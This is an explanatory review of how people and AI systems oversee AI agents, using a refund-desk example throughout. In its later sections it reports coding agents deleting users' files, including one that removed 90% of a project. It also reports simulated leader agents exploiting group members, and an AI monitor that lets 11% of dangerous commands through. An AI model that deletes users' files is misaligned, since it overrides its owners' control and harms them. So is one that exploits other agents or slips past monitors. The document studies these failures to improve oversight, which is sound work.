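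The two studies probably reached different results on bad advice because group members can prove the answer to a logic puzzle to each other, but they can't prove that a defendant will reoffend. The puzzle solvers had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, while Chiang and colleagues' groups had not. Refund claims involve both provable and unprovable questions. A clerk can show her colleagues that the agent misread the delivery date, but if they disagree about when a jacket tore, they may let the agent's verdict decide.

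Discussion can also fail to bring out what the members know. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave members of small groups partly different facts about candidates in a student election. Each group had enough information to identify the best candidate, but no single member did. The groups tended to discuss the facts that everyone already had, and often chose a weaker candidate. Later research on these "hidden profiles" has found the same tendency many times. This is partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each of three members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Members also tend to defend the choice they arrived with. The chair of a refund panel should therefore ask what each member knows that is not in the file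 before anyone gives a verdict, in case, for example, only one clerk has phoned the courier.

Groups may be better suited to deciding whether to use a system at all. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 individuals and eight groups of non-experts about an Austrian algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of employment. Individuals studied the explanations of the algorithm in more depth and did better on the study's tasks. Groups built a shared understanding and used the explanations to find arguments for and against deploying it. The sample is too small to measure either advantage, but the result is consistent with having a panel set the agent's limits and individuals check its decisions.

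### The hybrid confirmation tree

Some of Chiang and colleagues' groups let the AI break ties between people. The hybrid confirmation tree does the opposite, using a person to break ties between another person and the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe the procedure:

1. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
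3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that judgement decides it.

When there are two possible answers, the AI's decision is overturned only if two people independently reject it. For the refund agent, this leaves the same 129 errors as having a second clerk confirm every change, if clerks who cannot see the agent's decision still catch 60% of its errors and wrongly reject 1% of its correct decisions.

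Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. They simulated the tree by combining the AI's answers with judgements that people had made without AI advice, for every possible pair of people.

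In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 on average. When the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 points less often than those people. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the tree was right about 10 points more often.

The reason lies in how each method handles disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases.

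| When the first person and the AI disagree | Final answer right if the first person sees the advice and decides | Final answer right if a second person decides independently |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw contrary advice mostly kept their original answer, whether or not it was right. An independent second person had no answer to defend, and so sided with a correct AI about twice as often as they did. But the second person rejected the AI's mistakes less than half the time, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. In 100 cases with 34 disagreements, these rates give about 21 correct resolutions under the tree and between 17 and 18 under the usual arrangement.

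Even when the AI's advice was explained, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three of the worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so a tiebreaker was almost guessing and added little.

The following formula gives the tree's accuracy if people and the AI err independently and both people are equally good:

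$$\pi=p_H\,p_{AI}+p_H^2(1-p_{AI})+(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

Here *p*<sub>H</sub> is the chance that a person is right without the AI, and *p*<sub>AI</sub> is the chance that the AI is right. The terms cover the three ways to reach a correct decision: the first person and the AI are both right, the two people outvote a wrong AI, or the AI and the second person outvote a wrong first person.

The tree has fewer errors than the AI alone only when the mistakes that both people correct outnumber the correct decisions that both people reject. That happens when

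$$\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}>\sqrt{\frac{p_{AI}}{1-p_{AI}}}$$

For the tree to make fewer errors than a refund agent that is right 98% of the time, the clerks must each be right more than 87.5% of the time on their own. A single clerk whose independent judgement replaced the agent's would have to be right more than 98% of the time. If the clerks are right 90% of the time, the tree leaves 136 errors in 10,000 decisions, compared with the agent's 200.

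The drawback is the extra work. The first clerk decides all 10,000 claims from scratch, and a second clerk decides the 1,160 on which the first disagrees with the agent. At five minutes each, that takes 930 hours a week, or about 23 full-time clerks, to avoid 64 errors. A retailer would probably not do this for £40 refunds. An employer screening a few dozen applicants might, especially since this would also record each reviewer's unaided judgement.

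An organisation can improve the tree by using its best reviewer as the tiebreaker. In the five datasets where the same people judged cases with and without advice, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better in a tree with a highly accurate tiebreaker than with AI advice. Even the most accurate third did nearly six points better. The tiebreaker was needed in only 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

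Berger and colleagues did not test working teams. The people who made the original judgements did not know that anyone would combine their answers with a second person's. In a real tree, the first clerk would know that the agent was also judging the claim and that a colleague would settle any disagreement. Cymek's participants checked less under these conditions. Individual feedback might prevent this, and it is easy to give because the tree records every judgement separately.

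### AI in breast cancer screening

A much larger Swedish trial tested AI as a partial replacement for a second reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to the standard practice of having two radiologists read each woman's scans.

In the AI group, software scored each woman's risk of having breast cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also supported the radiologists in interpreting the scans.

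| | Two radiologists without AI | One or two radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and the reading workload fell by 44.2%. The sensitivity figures reported by epocrates differ by more than chance would easily explain.

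Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are the best measure of harm in the table because they include cancers that the readers missed. The figures in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) amount to about 11 fewer interval cancers among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The trial did establish that the rate was not meaningfully worse, despite the readers' much smaller workload.

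The extra detections came with few extra false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group for further tests. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

A separate trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that AI can do the work of a second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and that AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

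Screening resembles the refund desk more than most laboratory tasks do, in that the radiologists are professionals whose decisions have real consequences, and they are looking for something that occurs in fewer than 1% of cases. But the Swedish trial measured how many cancers radiologists and software found together, and an accurate system can improve that total even if radiologists rarely correct it. The trial therefore doesn't show how often radiologists catch the software's mistakes. It does support giving two reviewers to the riskiest cases and one to the rest.

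In the Swedish trial, radiologists, not the software, decided which women to recall. Radiologists in many screening programmes make some of these decisions together. In an earlier trial in Malmö, for example, they discussed every scan that at least one reader had found suspicious, according to *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*.

Such meetings appear to affect the number of false alarms. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites research in which double reading led to more recalls than single reading without a consensus meeting, but fewer with one. Double reading would be expected to increase recalls if either reader's suspicion is enough for a recall. A meeting can dismiss some of those suspicions, but some of the women it clears turn out to have cancer. In two studies, women whose scans had been dismissed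 at a meeting had more interval cancers than women whom both readers had initially cleared. But at least one reader had found the dismissed scans suspicious, so this difference would probably exist even if the meetings made good decisions.

The Swedish AI trial cannot isolate the effect of discussion because it randomly assigned women to two arrangements that differed in the number of readers, which scans received two readers, and what information the readers saw. To measure what discussion adds, a trial would need to keep all of these the same and randomly send some disagreements to a meeting and others to a third radiologist working alone.

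## Tests of groups of AI agents that vote, agree or follow a leader

Hiring more clerks is expensive, so a retailer may prefer to have other AI agents check its refund agent. Researchers have tested several ways of organising groups of agents, mostly by counting how many set tasks each group completes. Adding agents greatly improved results on some tasks, made little difference on others, and sometimes made results much worse.

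In the simplest arrangement, a single agent handles the whole claim. Independent agents each work on the same claim without seeing each other's work, and software merges their outputs. A lead agent divides up the claim, perhaps giving one helper the delivery record and another the photographs, then checks what they return and decides. Debating peers have no leader, and they read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree or run out of rounds. The retailer is still accountable for the decision in all four arrangements.

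### The largest comparison

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested these four structures and a hybrid in which a lead agent's helpers can also message each other. They used nine models: GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions (August 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro (spring 2025), and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 (February, May and September 2025). Each team had three working agents, plus a lead agent where the structure needed one. They took 20 to 100 tasks from each of six benchmarks.

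Every structure had the same tools and task instructions. The researchers matched the total amount of reasoning at an average of 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, so the members of a team had to share the same total that a single agent could use alone.

| Type of task | One agent | Independent agents | Lead agent | Debating peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
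| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work, such as email and calendars | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth benchmark, which involves typing commands into a computer terminal, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time on average, independent agents 35.0%, and teams with a lead agent 27.8%.

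Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts are separate. One agent can read news about a merger while another reads official filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make an object in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. When a lead agent instead gave these steps to three helpers, they spent much of their budget on messages. An ordinary refund claim also takes only a few steps, but a disputed claim involving photographs, courier records and a customer's history would be easier to divide.

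In this experiment the software joined the independent agents' three outputs together without comparing them or counting votes, so their poor results are not evidence against majority voting.

There is also reason to doubt that the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for one agent and 21.5 for teams with a lead agent, although their average success rates were almost the same (46.6% and 46.3%). Those figures imply that the teams used about three times as many tokens, which would have given them an advantage in the comparison.

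### What error amplification means

According to the same paper, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, debating peers 7.8 times and teams with a lead agent 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation came from coordination failures. They do not count wrong answers. A single agent failed on more than half the tasks, so no team could have failed 17 times as often.

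A second measure compares wrong results directly:

$$A_{\text{task}}=\frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

Here *E* is the share of tasks that the team or the single agent fails. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of the team's *E* to the single agent's at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and about 1.0 for teams with a lead agent or debating peers. If the refund agent's 200 errors rose in the same proportion, independent agents would make 236. Multiplying the 200 errors by 17.2 instead would give 3,440, so the estimate depends greatly on which measure is quoted.

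Checking by a lead agent reduced some kinds of mistake. In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents failed to use information they had already found, compared with 8% for teams with a lead agent. But the hybrid teams had a new problem, with agents misreading messages or getting in each other's way in 12% of cases.

### When extra agents stop helping

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistic they cite (*p* = 0.004) is for a different result, that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do well. The term that measures shrinking gains had a *p*-value of 0.105 once they allowed for having only six benchmarks, so the apparent decline in gains could easily be due to chance.

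The threshold also held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and terminal tests. But each score is based on only 20 tasks, so an agent that did well alone partly by luck would tend to outscore its team even if extra agents made no difference.

The idea is still plausible because a better agent leaves fewer errors for others to correct. A refund agent that is right on 98% of claims is far above the threshold, so a retailer should not assume that a team would do better.

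The researchers also built a formula for choosing a structure, which picked the best one in 87% of the cases held back from their original data. When they tried it on web research with three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), it wrongly chose the hybrid for all three. The best teams succeeded on 48% to 50% of these tasks, while single agents succeeded on 45%, 36% and 34%. Teams of newer models can therefore still outperform single agents on hard tasks, but a firm would have to test which structure suits its own work.

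### Voting and reaching agreement

The decision rule can matter as much as the group's structure. Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared decision rules for debating agents and found that voting worked better on reasoning tasks and consensus worked better on knowledge tasks. This may be because voting preserves separate attempts at a calculation, while discussion lets an agent that knows a fact share it with the others.

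Much of the benefit of a group can come from taking the most common answer, without discussion. Yang and colleagues, whose work on shared wrong answers came up earlier, tested small Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024 on mathematics and general knowledge. A single answer was right 45.4% of the time on average. Taking the most common of several answers from one model raised this to 53.2%, and a vote after several agents had debated raised it to 56.3%. Accuracy was no better when another model judged the agents' answers (55.9%), but it reached 59.9% when the agents' arguments were compared only where they diverged.

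That last method did best where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, recovering the right answer in 65% of these cases on one mathematics benchmark and 82% on another. A majority vote gets all such cases wrong by definition, so the overall gain of three or four percentage points is a fairer measure of what the method adds.

A group can also stop too early. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give an example in which three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading each other's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13, so the majority now has the correct answer, 13. Software that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17. The researchers propose accepting an answer only when enough agents have supported it for a set number of consecutive rounds. The retailer could similarly require two rounds of agreement before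 its agents pay a large claim.

The example is only an illustration and doesn't show how often majorities flip. To measure how often agents change their answers, the researchers had Llama 3.1-8B (July 2024) exchange answers with the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). On 100 general-knowledge questions, Llama changed 64 answers and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. DeepSeek-R1 changed one answer and went from 62% to 63%. Oddly, Llama finished 16 points ahead of the model whose reasoning it had read, which copying alone cannot explain.

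Ruan and colleagues then prove that their procedure never makes answers worse from round to round, provided that an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Rising averages do not establish that condition, since an agent can improve overall and still abandon some correct answers. In the tests, the procedure mainly saved time, cutting the average wait by a factor of 1.2 to 20 compared with existing methods while keeping accuracy within 2.5% of theirs.

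### Conformity among agents

Agents sometimes talk each other into mistakes. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had groups of seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined in the first half of 2025. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 (June 2023 version), GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and Llama 3.3 (December 2024). Each agent called a claim true or false and stated its confidence. A formula then combined each agent's answer with those of the agents it was connected to.

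With the best setting of the formula, GPT-4o agents that each saw two neighbours took 5.1 rounds to agree and were right 79% of the time. When every agent saw all the others, they agreed in 3.4 rounds and were right 85% of the time. More connections helped on average, but they also produced more errors that agents held with high confidence, especially when the formula gave an agent's own judgement little weight. A clerk who receives a unanimous, confident verdict from such a group has little reason to check it.

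The accuracy of a group with a lead agent depended on that agent's ability. A GPT-4o leader was right 82% of the time, even though half its helpers ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. When the models were swapped, the GPT-3.5 leader was right 77% of the time. Its decisions matched those of its GPT-3.5 helpers 81% of the time and those of its GPT-4o helpers 69% of the time, although the GPT-4o helpers were more accurate. A retailer that pays for a strong model should therefore make it the leader, at least for tasks like this one. In web research, by contrast, Kim and colleagues found that strong helpers mattered more than a strong leader.

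Han and colleagues report only that the standard errors were below nine percentage points, so the smaller differences among the seven-agent groups may be noise. In their setting for fully independent agents, the formula ignored the neighbours' answers, but the agents still read those answers before answering again, so they were not fully independent.

### Agents that could leave their leader

In all these tests the agents worked towards a common result. *The Delegation Dilemma* considers a leader that can gain at its members' expense. In large groups, as explained earlier, the threat of one member leaving does little to deter this. Very small groups have a different problem, because they share the fixed cost among too few members. If a member who delegates saves its share of a cost *κ* but loses *ℓ* by giving up control, joining is worthwhile only when

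$$m\ge\frac{\kappa}{\kappa-\ell}$$

where *m* is the size of the group.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated this with 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model from 2026. Each group lost 1 per round, and each member except the leader, or centre, also lost 0.6. With these values, agents gain by joining groups of three or more, and the threat that members will leave should deter the centre in groups of up to seven. Thirty agents would therefore need at least five centres.

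To exploit a member, a centre chose it and took 0.4 from it each round. The instructions called this "alternative treatment" and told every agent to maximise its own total payoff. After each five-round period, exploited members had to leave, and other members could leave. Departing agents could join another centre, work alone or offer to lead a new group.

Centres continued to exploit members even though members could leave. Groups grew to as many as 14 agents, lost members and formed again. In the five simulations that began with a single centre, centres exploited members in 52.9% of the rounds that members spent in groups after the first period. In the five that began with every agent on its own, the figure was 42.2%. Centres captured 104.4% of the total gain from sharing costs in the first set of simulations, which left the other members collectively worse off than if they had all worked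 alone. In the second set, centres captured 91.9% of the gain.

The mathematical model assumes that a centre cannot replace a member who leaves. In the simulation, a centre could recruit new members, and former members often got the chance to return. Each agent also knew only how centres had treated it, not how they had treated others. For the joint refund desk described earlier, this suggests that the threat of leaving will be weak if other retailers are waiting to join. Publishing each leader's record might strengthen the threat, but the simulation did not test that. It also had no version in which agents could not leave, so it cannot show how much exploitation the option to leave prevented.

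The researchers also gave 1,988 of the centres' decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, under identical conditions. Sol started new exploitation in 41.8% of cases and Luna in 31.8%. In written explanations for cases where only Sol did so, Luna mostly mentioned the harm of losing members, while Sol more often expected to replace them. The more capable model was therefore no more trustworthy as a leader here. But both models were playing a game whose instructions rewarded taking from others, so the results are poor evidence that a refund agent would exploit others unprompted.

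### Rules that agents write for themselves

In AgentCity, a system designed by Ruan and Zhang, agents make rules and human owners face penalties. Ruan and Zhang argue that the group as a whole will behave as people want if most owners are reasonable and keep their own agents under control. They designed a pre-registered experiment to test this claim, with 50 to 1,000 agents sharing a pool of resources in an artificial economy. It covers how the agents divide work, make rules and cope as their number grows.

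Ruan and Zhang also say that AgentCity's design would prevent agents from passing a rule that breaks the constitution and stop a failure in one branch of government from spreading unchecked. Both claims depend on the automatic checks catching every violation. The design also relies on built-in "clerk" agents to run debates and turn agreed rules into code. Ruan and Zhang leave how to make those agents electable to future work. The public ledger would show which service performed a task but not what happened inside that service. A test in an artificial economy cannot show whether a real company would fix its agent after paying a penalty.

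Researchers have tested parts of similar designs on a smaller scale. Ruan and Zhang describe a 2024 study by Zhao, Wang and Peng in which voting methods that use each agent's full ranking of the options were more accurate than choosing the option with the most votes. The agents in that study voted honestly, so it does not show how well the methods work when agents vote strategically. In another experiment, five language-model agents managed a shared resource with full efficiency when they could make agreements and punish violations, but failed when they could only communicate. This result supports giving a group some means of enforcement, at least in a simple game.

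### People who receive advice from several AIs

A retailer might instead show the verdicts of several agents to a clerk and let her decide. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how such panels affect people. In the main study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. For each prediction, they gave their own answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, then gave a final answer. The AIs were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and each was right on 70% of cases. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote their explanations.

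Decisions were more accurate with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% versus 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of about 68% versus 64%), but there was no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among three advisers had a strong influence on people, whether the advisers were right or wrong:

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
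|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong at first, all three AIs right: person switched | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Person wrong at first, two of three AIs right: person switched | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Person right at first, all three AIs wrong: person switched | 79% | 58% | 68% |
| Person right at first, two of three AIs wrong: person switched | 40% | 25% | 35% |

When all three AIs were wrong, people who had the correct answer usually gave it up. One dissenting AI roughly halved how often this happened, but it also made people less likely to accept good advice. The researchers did not control when the AIs agreed, so the cases that divided them may have been harder.

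Following a unanimous panel was often reasonable. Three advisers who are each right 70% of the time and err independently will be right in about 93% of the cases where they agree. The panel's advisers were less independent because they had all learned from the same data. Copies of one refund agent would have the same problem, so the clerk's screen should not present three matching verdicts as three separate confirmations.

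This experiment also weakens the case for having clerks decide before they see the agent's verdict, which is one remedy for anchoring. The people in this study decided first and still abandoned many correct answers after seeing the AI's. The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this problem because it doesn't let anyone revise their judgment of a claim after seeing the AI's.

### From benchmark scores to harm

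Benchmarks usually give the same score, zero, to a team that stops without an answer and a team that confidently gives a wrong one. At the refund desk, the first team might leave a claim for staff to handle in the morning, while the second might pay a fraudster. Benchmarks also tend to count every failure equally. Suppose one group of agents makes 150 errors, all overpayments of £40, and another makes 100 of the same overpayments and wrongly refuses 20 valid claims for £900 each. The second group scores better because it makes only 120 errors, but it causes £22,000 of losses, compared with £6,000 for the first.

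Single agents also failed far more often in these tests than the refund agent does, which gave their teams more errors to correct. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, and a retailer choosing an agent in December 2026 would probably use a stronger one. No test compared groups whose owners had to answer for mistakes with groups whose owners did not, so the results concern how to organise agents and provide little evidence about whether accountability improves their decisions.

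The retailer could get more relevant evidence by running each structure on several thousand old claims that an auditor has already decided, with the payment system disconnected. For each group, it should add up the money wrongly paid and wrongly refused, and count the claims left for staff. The comparison should include a single agent that decides each claim several times and takes the most common answer, using the same amount of computing as the groups.

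## Usage data, failure reports and surveys from organisations that use agents

Most of the experiments described so far used invented tasks, but usage data show how people supervise agents on real projects. Some of the most detailed data come from the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

### Approvals and interruptions of a coding agent

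Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

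Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They are also an unusual group. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the report came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked what the agent did had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

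Neither figure measures how often users catch an agent's mistakes, because Anthropic calculated them as shares of all sessions and all turns, and did not count how many of those contained a mistake. A programmer who interrupts 9 turns in 100 might be catching all the agent's mistakes or none of them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Others happened because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), or because the user already had enough help (7%) or wanted to take the next step personally (7%). If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, only about three of their nine interruptions respond to something like an error. The auto-approval figure doesn't measure missed errors either, because someone who lets the agent run may still read all its code before using it.

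A fall in interventions can be a good sign. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The report also covers agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and customer service made up a few per cent at most. Refund clerks can't test a decision the way programmers can test code by running it, so they may not learn to supervise agents in the same way.

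### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If an agent is wrong 2% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of its actions and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to object to some things. But plans involve choices on which sensible programmers differ, so users have more reason to reject them. The settings people choose are better evidence. A quarter of sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of users who run the agent from the command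 line have written rules that let some commands run without a permission request.

To measure inattention directly, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to use the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

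This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in the use of an agent, but fatigue may not explain all of the decline. People who click through requests without reading them get through more of them, so the testers who had seen 50 requests may have been careless from the start. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer assumed that she catches every error at first, whereas these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. A refund clerk with a 13.6% catch rate would correct 27 of the agent's 200 errors, and her review would do net harm if she wrongly overrode more than about 0.28% of correct decisions.

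Anthropic ran the test to support its upcoming switch to "auto mode" as the default on several plans. In auto mode, an AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that this was better than constant requests for approval, but noted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it still let 11% through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

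In the earlier engineering post, Anthropic reported that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from real use and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

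### A comparison that selection could explain

Anthropic's August article also compares real sessions. Its safety software had flagged some sessions for review, and another model then graded the harm in them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That looks like strong evidence for auto mode, but the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the software flagged in each group. In the following invented example, both modes are equally safe:

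| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 24 | 24 |
| Harmless sessions flagged by mistake | 357 | 976 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. People who follow that advice do their most dangerous work under manual approval, which would raise the rate of serious harm in that mode even if manual approval worked well. The test with planted commands is more convincing because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands.

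### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files on people's computers between February 2024 and March 2026. They found 205 on GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any harm.

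User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including six of those 80, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. A refund clerk would face the same difficulty if she were asked to "apply rule 4.2 to claim 8817" without being told that this meant refusing a customer £900.

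Model failures contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software connecting the model to the computer contributed to 218, so user review was the least common of the three factors. Some protections failed because users had switched them off to get work done. One user disabled protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

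Auto-approval contributed to 28% of the reported failures, but the reports are not enough to estimate how much it adds to the risk, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. A share of 28% is about what one would expect if auto-approval made no difference and users auto-approved 28% of all agent sessions, but if they auto-approve only 10%, it looks much more dangerous.

Which failures become public also depends on who notices them and where they complain. Users are likely to post about losing a drive, but may never find out that an agent leaked their password. Claude Code appears in 97 of the reports and Google's Gemini in 32, but this doesn't mean Gemini is safer, because it may have fewer users or its users may complain elsewhere.

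Zhong and colleagues propose a system that shows users what an agent's commands did to their files and holds all changes until they accept them. It asks permission in advance only for access to sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes, but only if she spotted the damage. The retailer could hold each day's refunds until the evening and show a clerk the recipients and amounts before paying. As with the approval gate, the clerk would also have to see refusals.

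### What firms fear, and whether agents wear out their overseers

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten people who work on AI governance in large firms and on a survey of 370 executives. Interviewees worried that staff with no technical training were creating thousands of agents that nobody monitored. Some feared agents that keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear owner to stop them.

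Another fear was that an agent inherits the access rights of the person who creates it. If the retailer's finance director builds an agent that can read customers' bank details and shares it with the refund desk, any clerk who can question the agent may be able to obtain those details, even though the retailer's own systems would not show them to her. Nearly all the interviewees wanted firms to start by listing their agents and each agent's owner.

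The interviews show what specialists worry about but not how often those problems occur. In the survey, about 80% of executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and the paper ends with a prototype of an information card that such software could fill in automatically.

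Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of agents itself undermines oversight. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging a rapid stream of plans, commands and results. The more she delegates, the less she practises the work and the less able she is to spot mistakes. They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train new models on approvals that people gave without thinking.

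Much of their evidence comes from older research on automation and from studies of chatbots, so the argument is more a prediction about agents than a measurement of them. The rise in interruptions among Claude Code's experienced users is weak evidence against it, but interruptions could also have risen because these users' tasks got harder, even as their attention declined. Repeating the planted-command test on the same programmers over a year of ordinary work would help settle the question.

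Anthropic argues against designs that require approval for every action, and wants users to have a clear view of the agent's work and an easy way to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at important moments, and want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep practising the underlying work. The retailer could adopt parts of both approaches by dropping approvals for routine claims and having each clerk decide a few claims a day without the agent.

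### Who owns AI inside firms

Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain in August 2025, according to HR Dive. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that a third of them did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. Greenberg's *Workers Expect AI to Take On a Third Of Their Workload* reports that, asked who should answer for an agent's failure, 20% of respondents chose the person using it, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, while 39% said that nobody was responsible or that they did not know. Greenberg's figures probably cover only the British half of the sample, since some differ slightly from the overall ones.

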